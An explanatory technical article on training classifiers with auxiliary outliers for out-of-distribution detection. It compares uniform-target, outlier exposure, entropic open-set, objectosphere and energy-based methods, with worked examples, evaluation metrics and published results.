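# Training classifiers on outliers: uniform targets, reject classes, objectosphere losses and energy margins

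## The task: a classifier that can decline to answer

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. If the list holds ten kinds of animal, the classifier returns one of those ten names for every image, including a chest X-ray or a square of static. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify such inputs so that a system can abstain or hand the case to a person. Many detectors leave the classifier unchanged and use only its outputs. Other methods change the training. Developers show the network unrelated inputs, called auxiliary outliers, alongside the labelled examples, and add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) that penalises the network's usual confident behaviour on those outliers. Researchers have proposed several such terms, and comparing them requires shared notation and a clear definition of what the system should detect.

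### Logits, softmax and the missing option

For an input $x$, the last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The softmax probabilities sum to 1 for every $x$, so lowering the probability of one known class must raise that of at least one other. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, observe that the softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes". The closest it can come is to give each class a probability of $1/K$, and ordinary training does not specifically encourage this on inputs the network was not trained on.

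Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier the logits (10, 0, 0). Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, softmax assigns class 1 a probability of 22,026/22,028, or 0.99991, and each of the other classes about 0.00005. Nothing in these probabilities shows that the input is an outlier. This example is useful for comparing all the losses in this family, because they push the three logits toward different values.

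Real networks behave this way too. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted class received a probability of 91% on average. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove more generally that if a network's units compute $\max(0, t)$, its top probability approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input. The multiplied input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the multiplier. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, but pixel values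 are bounded, so the noise experiment is probably more relevant for images.

The 91% was misleading as a probability, but the score was still fairly useful for ranking inputs. Real digits mostly scored even higher, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

### Foreign inputs and hard ones

Training on outliers is meant to help a classifier reject different outliers at test time. Dhamija and colleagues call the outliers used in training "known unknowns" and those that appear only at test time "unknown unknowns". To keep the two separate, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took 80 million small web images as auxiliary outliers and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the two standard photograph collections they used for testing. Otherwise, a good result might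 only mean that the network had memorised what to reject. Training on known unknowns does not always help with unknown unknowns. When Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with CIFAR photographs as the outliers, it became no more robust to handwritten letters, although training on letters did help against photographs.

A classifier can also make mistakes on inputs that belong to its task. For example, a digit classifier may label a smudged 4 as a 9. Abstaining on such inputs is the older problem of selective classification, which people have mostly studied separately from OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue for combining the two. Their test stream contains in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets right, in-distribution inputs that it gets wrong, and OOD inputs, and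 the system should answer only on the ones it gets right. On this view, mistaking a hard in-distribution input for an OOD one does no harm if the answer would have been wrong anyway.

A score that is good at one job can be bad at the other. In an experiment on 200 ImageNet classes, Xia and Bouganis found that a score called energy (defined below) separated OOD images from in-distribution ones better than the maximum softmax probability did. The improvement came largely from ranking the classifier's errors closer to its correct answers, which made energy worse on the combined task. Selective classifiers have the opposite problem. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports tests of sixteen methods on OOD images. With a target of answering 99% of in-distribution inputs, no method rejected all the outliers. With a target of 70%, which means declining three in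 ten in-distribution inputs, eleven of the sixteen answered fewer than 1% of the outliers on two of the datasets, MNIST and SVHN.

### Two probabilities

Suppose inputs come from a pool in which a share $p(i)$ is in-distribution and a share $p(o) = 1 - p(i)$ consists of outliers. Write $p(x|i)$ and $p(x|o)$ for how densely each group covers the point $x$. Then the probability that $x$ is in-distribution is

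$$p(i|x)=\left(1+\frac{p(o)}{p(i)}\cdot\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}\right)^{-1}$$

If an input has density 0.02 under the in-distribution and 0.08 under the outlier distribution, and the pool contains equal shares of each, $p(i|x)$ is 0.2. If outliers make up four fifths of the pool, it falls to about 0.06. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing the shares never changes which of two inputs ranks higher. The ranking can change if the outliers come from a different source. A network is trained on auxiliary outliers, so it can only learn $p(i|x)$ relative to those, and this is the ideal detection score only if the test outliers come from the same source.

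The other quantity is $p(y|x,i)$, the probability of class $y$ given that $x$ is in-distribution. Ordinary training on labelled examples estimates this quantity, which contains no information about whether $x$ is in-distribution. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three known classes and a fourth that training never included. One input has true probabilities (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10) and another has (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97). Conditional on the known classes, both inputs have probability one third for each class, so no threshold on the maximum probability can separate them. The problem is worse for an input with true probabilities (0.03, 0, 0, 0.97), because a perfect estimate of $p(y|x,i)$ assigns probability 1 to class 1 even though the input almost certainly belongs to the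 unseen class.

So a system that has to catch both kinds of trouble needs both quantities. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the optimal rule, which is to reject $x$ when

$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\left(1-\max_y p(y|x,i)\right)+c_{out}\,\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}>c_{in}$$

Here $c_{in}$ is the cost of rejecting an in-distribution input, $c_{out}$ is the cost of answering an outlier, and the remaining weight falls on wrong answers. With $c_{in}=0.1$ and $c_{out}=0.2$, an input with a top class probability of 0.95 and a density ratio of 0.1 gives a sum of 0.055, so the system answers. If the ratio rises to 1, the sum is 0.235 and the system rejects the input, even though the class probability is still 0.95. If the ratio stays at 0.1 but the class probability falls to 0.8, the sum is 0.16 and the system also rejects. The term $p(x|o)$ describes the outliers met in use, which aren't available in advance,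 so auxiliary outliers are used in their place.

### The training objective and the abstention rule

Nearly all the methods fit one template. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim in}\left[-\log \hat p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim out}\left[L_{out}(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class has high probability (0.22 at a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 at 0.1). The second averages a penalty $L_{out}$ over the auxiliary outliers, and the loss weight $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. The methods differ in $L_{out}$, which may make an outlier's class probabilities more equal, shorten its internal feature vector, assign it to an extra class or raise its energy. Some versions add a matching penalty on in-distribution inputs. Values of $\lambda$ do not carry over between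 methods because the penalties are on different scales. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) used 0.1, but the smaller value need not mean that the penalty has less influence.

Energy is a single number that summarises the logits. Leaving out a temperature setting that Liu and colleagues include in the general formula, it is

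$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy is roughly minus the largest logit. Ideally, it is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the energy by that constant. Logits (0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10) both give every class a softmax probability of one third, but their energies are −1.10 and −11.10. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a single pair of images, chosen to make the point. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The (10, 0, 0) outlier has an energy of about −10.0, so in a network where familiar inputs have energies near −10, it would look familiar by either score, and only changing the logits would help.

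At test time the system computes a score $S(x)$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, such as the maximum softmax probability or minus the energy. If $S(x) \ge t$, the system answers with its top class. Otherwise it abstains. Developers choose the threshold $t$ after training. The same rule can cover both hard inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, and *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) uses a single "reject" decision for both. The rule can also be used beyond images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies selective classification to mixed streams of text, using a Llama-2 language model with an extra class for OOD inputs.

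### Measuring the result

We can define all the usual measures with a made-up test of 20 in-distribution inputs, 17 of which the classifier gets right, and 10 OOD inputs. Each input's score is its maximum softmax probability.

| Score | In-distribution, right | In-distribution, wrong | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half. This count gives 163.5 out of the 200 pairs here, so the AUROC is about 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

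FPR95 is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the made-up test, that threshold is $t = 0.65$, which accepts 19 of the 20. It also accepts five of the ten OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. Some papers use the same name for the reverse quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the made-up test, the detector would have to catch all ten outliers, including the one at 0.95. It would then flag every in-distribution input too, and FPR95 would be 100% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

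Neither measure depends on whether the accepted answers are correct. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. At $t = 0.65$ the system answers 24 of 30 inputs, a coverage of 80%. Two of the 24 are misclassified and five are OOD inputs, which have no right answer, so the error rate is 7/24, or 29%. Raising $t$ to 0.95 lowers the error rate to 1 in 11 and coverage to 37%. These figures depend heavily on how common outliers are. With 100 OOD inputs spread over the scores in the same proportions, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but the error rate at $t = 0.65$ would rise to 75%. Xia and Bouganis point out that practitioners cannot control the share of outliers and usually know little about it.

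The correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by measuring the two groups separately. It is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly when it may accept only a fixed share of OOD inputs. If the system may accept 10% of the OOD inputs, the threshold is 0.95 and the rate is 10/20, or 50%. If it may accept 30%, the rate is 75%. The rate can depend heavily on the limit chosen. For an ordinary digit classifier tested on Devanagari characters, Dhamija and colleagues measured a rate of 90% when the classifier could accept one character in ten, and under 8% when it could accept one in a hundred.

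Calibration is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match its accuracy. About 80% of the predictions made at 80% confidence, for example, should be correct. The main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With one bin per row of the table, the gaps for the in-distribution inputs are 0.05, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.45, and the weighted average is 0.055. The 0.45 gap adds little because its bin holds only one input. Including the OOD inputs and counting each as an error raises the figure to 0.21, so a reported calibration error depends heavily on which inputs it covers. The choice of bins also matters, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticises the original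 definition for leaving it ambiguous.

Squaring every score in the table doesn't change the order of the inputs, so AUROC, FPR95 and the correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate stay the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that no strictly increasing transformation of a score changes AUROC or FPR95. The whole curve of error against coverage also stays the same, provided the threshold moves with the scores. If the threshold stays at 0.65, only the top two rows pass it, and coverage drops from 80% to 63%. Calibration error on the in-distribution inputs rises from 0.055 to 0.13, because it compares the scores themselves with observed accuracy. It doesn't apply to energy until someone converts the energy into a probability, since an energy of −11.19 is not a confidence that can be compared with accuracy.

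## Training outliers toward equal class probabilities

The most direct outlier penalty trains the network to give every class a probability of $1/K$, the closest that the softmax can come to "none of these". For an outlier $x'$, the uniform-target loss is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's prediction:

$$L_{out}(x')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat p_k(x')$$

Many papers write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they agree. With $U$ for the uniform distribution,

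$$KL(U\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{\hat p_k(x')}=L_{out}(x')-\log K$$

Since $\log K$ depends only on the number of classes, both versions have the same gradients. The minimum is $\log K$ for the cross-entropy and 0 for the divergence. Dhamija and colleagues' entropic open-set loss penalises outliers in the same way.

### The gradient on each logit

The softmax formula gives $\log\hat p_k = z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the loss is also

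$$L_{out}=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}z_j$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $\hat p_k$, and that of the average is $1/K$. The gradient on each logit is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{out}}{\partial z_k}=\hat p_k-\frac{1}{K}$$

For the outlier with logits (10, 0, 0), the first term is about 10.00 and the average logit is 3.33, so the loss is about 6.67. The gradient is about (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first logit falls and the other two rise until all three are equal and the loss reaches its minimum of log 3, or about 1.10.

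The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, train their classifier with $KL(U\|\hat p)$ because its gradients push predictions toward uniform more strongly than those of the reverse, $KL(\hat p\|U)$. The reverse has gradient $\hat p_k(\log\hat p_k+H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. For the (10, 0, 0) outlier, this is about (0.0009, −0.0005, −0.0005), roughly 700 times smaller than the gradient of $KL(U\|\hat p)$, so the reverse barely corrects the most confident mistakes.

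Both versions leave the common level of the logits, and therefore the energy, unconstrained. Logits of (0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10) both reach the minimum loss of 1.10. If familiar inputs have energies near −10, an outlier at (10, 10, 10) would easily pass an energy threshold despite having the lowest possible training loss.

In practice the level may still move in a helpful direction, though the loss does not guarantee it. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with uniform targets and tested it on images quite unlike its training photographs, such as digits and textures. FPR95 was lower with energy as the score (50.6%) than with the maximum softmax probability (54.8%).

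### Lee and colleagues' confidence loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added $KL(U\|\hat p)$ to the ordinary classifier training loss and called the result the confidence loss. They wanted training to separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because a threshold on a trained classifier's output can't reliably tell them apart if their scores are similar.

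They argued that the outliers used for this training should lie close to the known classes. They trained a small network on two clusters of points in a square 100 units wide. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the network stayed overconfident in places near the clusters. With 100 outliers from an inner square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters.

To get such outliers for images, they trained a generator alongside the classifier. A discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real, which keeps them near the data. The generator's loss is also lower when the classifier's predictions on its images are nearly uniform. This pushes the images away from the dense middle of each class. Training alternates between the networks, and the classifier uses the generated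 images as outliers.

Lee and colleagues first tested the loss with real outliers. They trained a classifier of house numbers (SVHN) with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. Its FPR95 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs absent from training, fell from 53.7% to 0.0%, and its classification accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2%. When they swapped the two datasets, the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers, but its FPR95 on LSUN rose from 86.0% to 89.5%, probably because house numbers are too narrow a set to represent everything outside CIFAR-10. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier with generated outliers instead lowered its FPR95 on LSUN to 60.9%.

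These results overstate how well the method detects new kinds of input, because Lee and colleagues tuned the loss weight, batch size and learning rate on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and one network for all test sets, the generator raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896.

The argument for nearby outliers also has a weakness. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) ran a similar two-cluster experiment with outliers close to the clusters, and the classifier still made highly confident predictions for many points further out. Logits that are equal at the training outliers can still diverge beyond them. Suppose two logits are equal at a distance of 12 from the centre, and the gap between them then grows by 0.1 per unit of distance.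 At a distance of 50, the gap is 3.8 and the top probability is 0.98.

When Vernekar and colleagues spread the outliers over the whole square, the uniform-target network separated the two groups well. They also found that the generator covered only part of the boundary when it was trained without a classifier that could already identify suitable outliers. Pixel values are bounded, so the problem with far-away points may be milder for images. But a generator that misses part of a boundary in two dimensions seems unlikely to cover one in thousands of dimensions.

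### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss and replaced the generator with large collections of real data. They trained their CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet classifiers normally for 100 epochs (passes through the labelled data), then for 10 more with the outlier term, at a starting learning rate one hundredth of the original. For Places365, a collection of scene photographs, they fine-tuned a pre-trained network with outliers for five epochs. For text, they added two epochs to the original five, using sentences from Wikipedia as outliers and a loss weight of 1.0. They chose the loss weights using artificial outliers such as noise, images with shuffled patches and averages of two photographs, so they did not use the test datasets for tuning.

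AUROC, averaged over the test sets and with the maximum softmax probability as the score, rose for every classifier:

| Classifier | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
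| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | WikiText-2 | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| TREC (question types) | WikiText-2 | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| SST (film reviews) | WikiText-2 | 0.616 | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of in-distribution images falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers dropped from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The averages include easy cases such as random noise and computer-drawn blobs, and the gains on images closely related to the training data were sometimes small. AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.757 for the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and from 0.615 to 0.631 for the Places365 classifier tested on 69 other kinds of scene. The improvement in the table may therefore not apply to unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

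The loss can also serve as the score. $L_{out}$ should be low for an outlier that the network has learned to reject, and it is high for a confidently classified input. Unlike the maximum probability, this score depends on the probability of every class. With four classes, the predictions (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.40, 0.40, 0.19, 0.01) share a maximum of 0.40, but their losses are 1.44 and 2.02. Hendrycks and colleagues found that replacing the maximum probability with this score helped most on datasets with many classes. For Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, the average false-alarm rate fell from 14.0% to 7.5%.

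The method is practical partly because it adds no output to the network, so a developer can briefly fine-tune an existing classifier and keep the same prediction code. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection was almost as good when they cut the outlier set to 50,000 images. Including outliers from the start of training worked better than adding them only during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 6.2% and the classification error from 5.27% to 4.26%, but it took more time and sometimes more memory.

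### When the outlier term is too strong

Outliers and labelled examples share the network's weights, so a penalty on one can affect the other. Consider a ten-class network and a kind of outlier that it cannot tell from a truck, with equal numbers of each in training. If the network gives the truck class probability $p$, each real truck raises the truck logit with a gradient of size $1-p$, and each outlier lowers it with a gradient of size $\lambda(p-0.1)$. These gradients cancel at $p=0.70$ when $\lambda=0.5$. When $\lambda=2$, they cancel at $p=0.40$, so the network becomes less confident on real trucks as well. More generally, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction under this loss is a blend of the true class probabilities and $1/K$.

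The warning signs therefore appear on held-out in-distribution data. Top probabilities fall, perhaps first in the classes that the outliers most resemble, and accuracy may then fall too. In the extreme case, the network gives every input equal probabilities, and the classification loss rises to $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes. An outlier loss close to $\log K$ is not a warning by itself, since successful training also produces it.

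Hendrycks and colleagues chose their weights to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, and fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 error only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Wan and colleagues measured slightly larger drops in accuracy with uniform targets than with ordinary training, at 0.4 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

### Softened targets

Wan and colleagues argue that the equal targets themselves make outlier detection worse. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and a classifier of trucks and cats might reasonably reflect that. Training toward uniform targets erases the resemblance by shrinking the differences between the outlier's logits, an effect they call over-softening.

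Their main theorem concerns the separation $\Delta$, the average maximum softmax probability on in-distribution inputs minus the average on outliers. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ be the average gap between the two largest logits for each group, and let $v_o^2$ be the variance of that gap among outliers. Then

$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}}-g(\mu_o)-\frac{g'(\mu_o)}{2}\,v_o^2+R,\qquad g(t)=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}}$$

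Here $g(t)$ is the lowest top probability possible with a gap of $t$, $g'$ is its derivative, and $R$ stands for the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues interpret the variance term as a penalty for shrinking the gaps too far.

The formula does not support that reading. With ten classes, an average gap of 1 and a variance of 1, the two outlier terms subtract 0.23 and 0.09. If every outlier has equal logits, the gaps and their variance are all 0, and the terms subtract only 0.10 in total. The definition of $\Delta$ leads to the same conclusion, because no top probability can fall below $1/K$, so for fixed in-distribution scores, $\Delta$ is largest when every outlier reaches $1/K$. Wan and colleagues also do not limit the size of $R$.

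Their conclusion also requires that flattening predictions on the outliers lowers confidence on in-distribution inputs too. The truck example shows how this could happen, and it seems plausible for outliers that share many features with a known class. But the theorem treats $\mu_i$ as a separate quantity, so it cannot prove that this happens.

The proposed remedy, AOE (Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure), replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction at a higher temperature. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ above 1 before the softmax flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. For the (10, 0, 0) outlier, $T=2$ gives a target of (0.987, 0.007, 0.007), and $T=10$ gives (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). With the target held fixed, the gradient on the first logit is 0.01 at $T=2$ and 0.42 at $T=10$, compared with 0.67 for a uniform target.

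Wan and colleagues prove that this shrinks the gaps less at each step, but not that it improves detection. Another proof in their appendix assumes that an outlier's true relation to the classes is the network's own prediction plus a little noise. If that were right, the best target would be roughly the unaltered prediction. Training toward that prediction gives a zero gradient, so outlier training would be unnecessary.

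The better-performing version trains the network and the temperature together. One penalty pulls the flattened prediction toward uniform, and another pulls the original prediction toward the flattened one. Both penalties are zero when the logits are equal, so equal probabilities are still the target for an outlier, but the method changes how strongly training pushes toward them.

It did improve detection in the reported tests. Wan and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates "near" test sets, which resemble the known classes, from "far" ones. They also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance. FPR95 was as follows:

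| Outlier target | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| Random soft labels | 19.2% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 50.2% |
| AOE, trained together | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% |

On the 200 ImageNet classes, AOE lowered FPR95 by about two points on both near and far sets, and accuracy returned to the level of ordinary training.

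The largest gain, 8.7 points on the far sets for CIFAR-100, is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Random labels achieved about half of that gain. More than three quarters of it came from SVHN, one of the four far datasets, where the result varied a lot between training runs. On a different network, WideResNet, the gain shrank to 1.3 points, from 36.3% to 35.0%. Uniform targets on WideResNet beat AOE on ResNet-18 by almost ten points, so a developer might do better to try another architecture before softening the targets.

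## Entropic open-set and objectosphere losses

Dhamija and colleagues proposed uniform targets in the same year as outlier exposure, but for open-set recognition, where a classifier has to identify the known classes and reject everything else. Their entropic open-set loss, $J_E$, is the usual cross-entropy for an in-distribution input. For an outlier it is $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\log\hat p_k(x)$, which is the uniform-target loss. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) treat the two methods as essentially equivalent apart from the weight on outliers, which is 0.5 for images in outlier exposure and 1 in $J_E$.

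Those two weights are not directly comparable. Outlier exposure averages the labelled examples and the outliers separately, so $\lambda$ alone sets their relative influence. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) instead takes one average over all training inputs, weighted equally, so the outliers' relative influence grows with their number. With 50,000 labelled images and 100,000 outliers, this is the same as setting $\lambda=2$ in outlier exposure.

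Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned existing classifiers on huge, varied collections of outliers. Dhamija and colleagues used narrower sets that resembled the known classes, such as letters for a digit classifier, and studied the effect on the network's internal features.

### Why feature length matters

The last layer of a classifier takes a feature vector $F(x)$ and computes each logit as $z_k=W_k\cdot F(x)+b_k$, where $W_k$ is a vector of weights and $b_k$ is a bias. If the biases are zero, shrinking $F(x)$ shrinks every logit by the same factor. The outlier with logits (10, 0, 0) has a top probability of 0.99991. Shrinking its feature vector to a tenth of its length reduces the logits to (1, 0, 0) and the top probability to 0.58. At zero length, each of the three classes gets a probability of one third.

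Dhamija and colleagues noticed that an ordinary digit classifier already produces shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar characters, and they wanted to increase the difference. They saw this as less restrictive than a reject class, which requires the features of all outliers to lie in one region. If an outlier looks like a 7, its feature vector can still point in the same direction as those of the 7s, as long as it is short.

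Their first theorem says that if the last layer has no biases, the zero vector minimises the entropic loss for an outlier, because all the logits are then zero and therefore equal. But other vectors can also make the logits equal. Suppose a network has three classes and four features, and the logit for class $k$ is feature $k$, so the fourth feature has no effect. The vectors (0, 0, 0, 50) and (10, 10, 10, 0) give logits of (0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10). Both reach the minimum loss of 1.10, although their lengths are 50 and 17.3. With ten classes and 1,024 features, the vectors that give equal logits form a subspace of at least 1,015 dimensions.

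A small rotation toward one class raises the top probability more for long vectors in this subspace than for short ones. If the vector of length 50 turns by 0.1 radians (about six degrees) toward class 1, the first logit rises to 5.0 and the top probability to 0.99. The same turn in a vector of length 2 raises the top probability only to 0.38.

### The objectosphere loss

To rule out the long solutions, Dhamija and colleagues added a penalty on length:

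$$J_R(x)=J_E(x)+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\|F(x)\|,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is in-distribution}\\[4pt] \|F(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier}\end{cases}$$

$\xi$ is the target minimum length for in-distribution inputs, and $\lambda$ weights only the length penalties. With $\xi=50$, an in-distribution input with length 40 adds $100\lambda$ to the loss, and one with length 60 adds nothing. An outlier with length 10 also adds $100\lambda$.

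According to the second theorem, the zero vector is now the only minimum for an outlier when there are no biases. The entropic term cannot fall below $\log K$, and the length term cannot fall below 0. The zero vector reaches both limits, while any other vector makes the length term positive. Uniform targets leave the common level of the logits free, but this minimum fixes it at 0, so an outlier there has an energy of $-\log K$.

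The condition on biases matters in practice. With biases of (2, 0, 0), the zero vector gives class 1 a probability of 0.79, and the two loss terms pull an outlier's features in different directions. The theorem also covers only the loss on training outliers, so it does not guarantee that a new kind of input will have short features.

Neither loss adds a separate output for rejection. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) therefore groups the entropic loss with plain softmax as "implicit" methods, which need a threshold on a score. Dhamija and colleagues suggest multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length:

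$$S(x)=\max_k \hat p_k(x)\cdot\|F(x)\|$$

Two inputs that each have a top probability of 0.9, but feature vectors of lengths 60 and 5, would then score 54 and 4.5. The product can exceed 1, so it is useful only for ranking, not as a probability.

### Digits with letters as outliers

In their first experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained LeNet++, a small network with two features, to classify MNIST digits. They used NIST letters as outliers. They measured feature length and the entropy of the predictions, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.303 when ten classes share it equally.

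| Training | Entropy, digits | Entropy, unknown inputs | Length, digits | Length, unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.015 | 0.318 | 94.9 | 32.3 |
| Entropic open-set | 0.050 | 1.984 | 50.1 | 1.5 |
| Objectosphere | 0.056 | 2.031 | 76.8 | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the entropic loss's uniform targets. With plain softmax, the digits' features were about three times as long as those of unknown inputs. The entropic loss raised this ratio to 33, and the objectosphere loss raised it only to 35. The unknown inputs' features were slightly longer with the objectosphere loss than with the entropic loss, but the digits' features lengthened by more, so the absolute gap was wider.

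Detection improved greatly. The next table gives the correct classification rate when the system is allowed to accept one unknown input in a thousand. The reject-class model was trained on the same letters, labeled as an eleventh class. NotMNIST contains character images unrelated to the handwritten letters.

| Unknown inputs | Plain softmax | Reject class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
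| Devanagari characters | 0.0% | 44.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| NotMNIST | 34.0% | 71.8% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.2% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

The reject class is a fairer comparison than the plain network, because the plain network was not trained on any letters. The advantage of the new losses over the reject class depends on how many Devanagari characters the system may accept. When it may accept one in ten, the reject class reaches 93.1% and both new losses reach 97.9%.

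### Photographs, and a worse result

The second experiment used ResNet-18 with 1,024 features and the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Dhamija and colleagues split the superclasses of CIFAR-100 (broad groups of related classes) in half, then trained on one half as outliers and tested on the other half and SVHN house numbers. In the table, "Scaled" means the objectosphere network with probability times length as its score.

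| Test set, false positive rate | Plain softmax | Reject class | Entropic | Objectosphere | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.01% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 18.6% | 25.5% |
| SVHN, 0.1% | 29.5% | 30.2% | 23.4% | 33.9% | 39.0% |
| SVHN, 1% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| SVHN, 10% | 64.7% | 69.8% | 62.1% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 half, 0.1% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
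| CIFAR-100 half, 1% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 half, 10% | 51.4% | 60.5% | 58.6% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than plain softmax trained without outliers. At a false positive rate of 0.0001, its correct classification rate was 0.1071, compared with 0.1924 for softmax. At that rate, only two of the 26,032 house numbers can be accepted, so this difference could easily be noise. But the entropic loss also did worse at the other three rates, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

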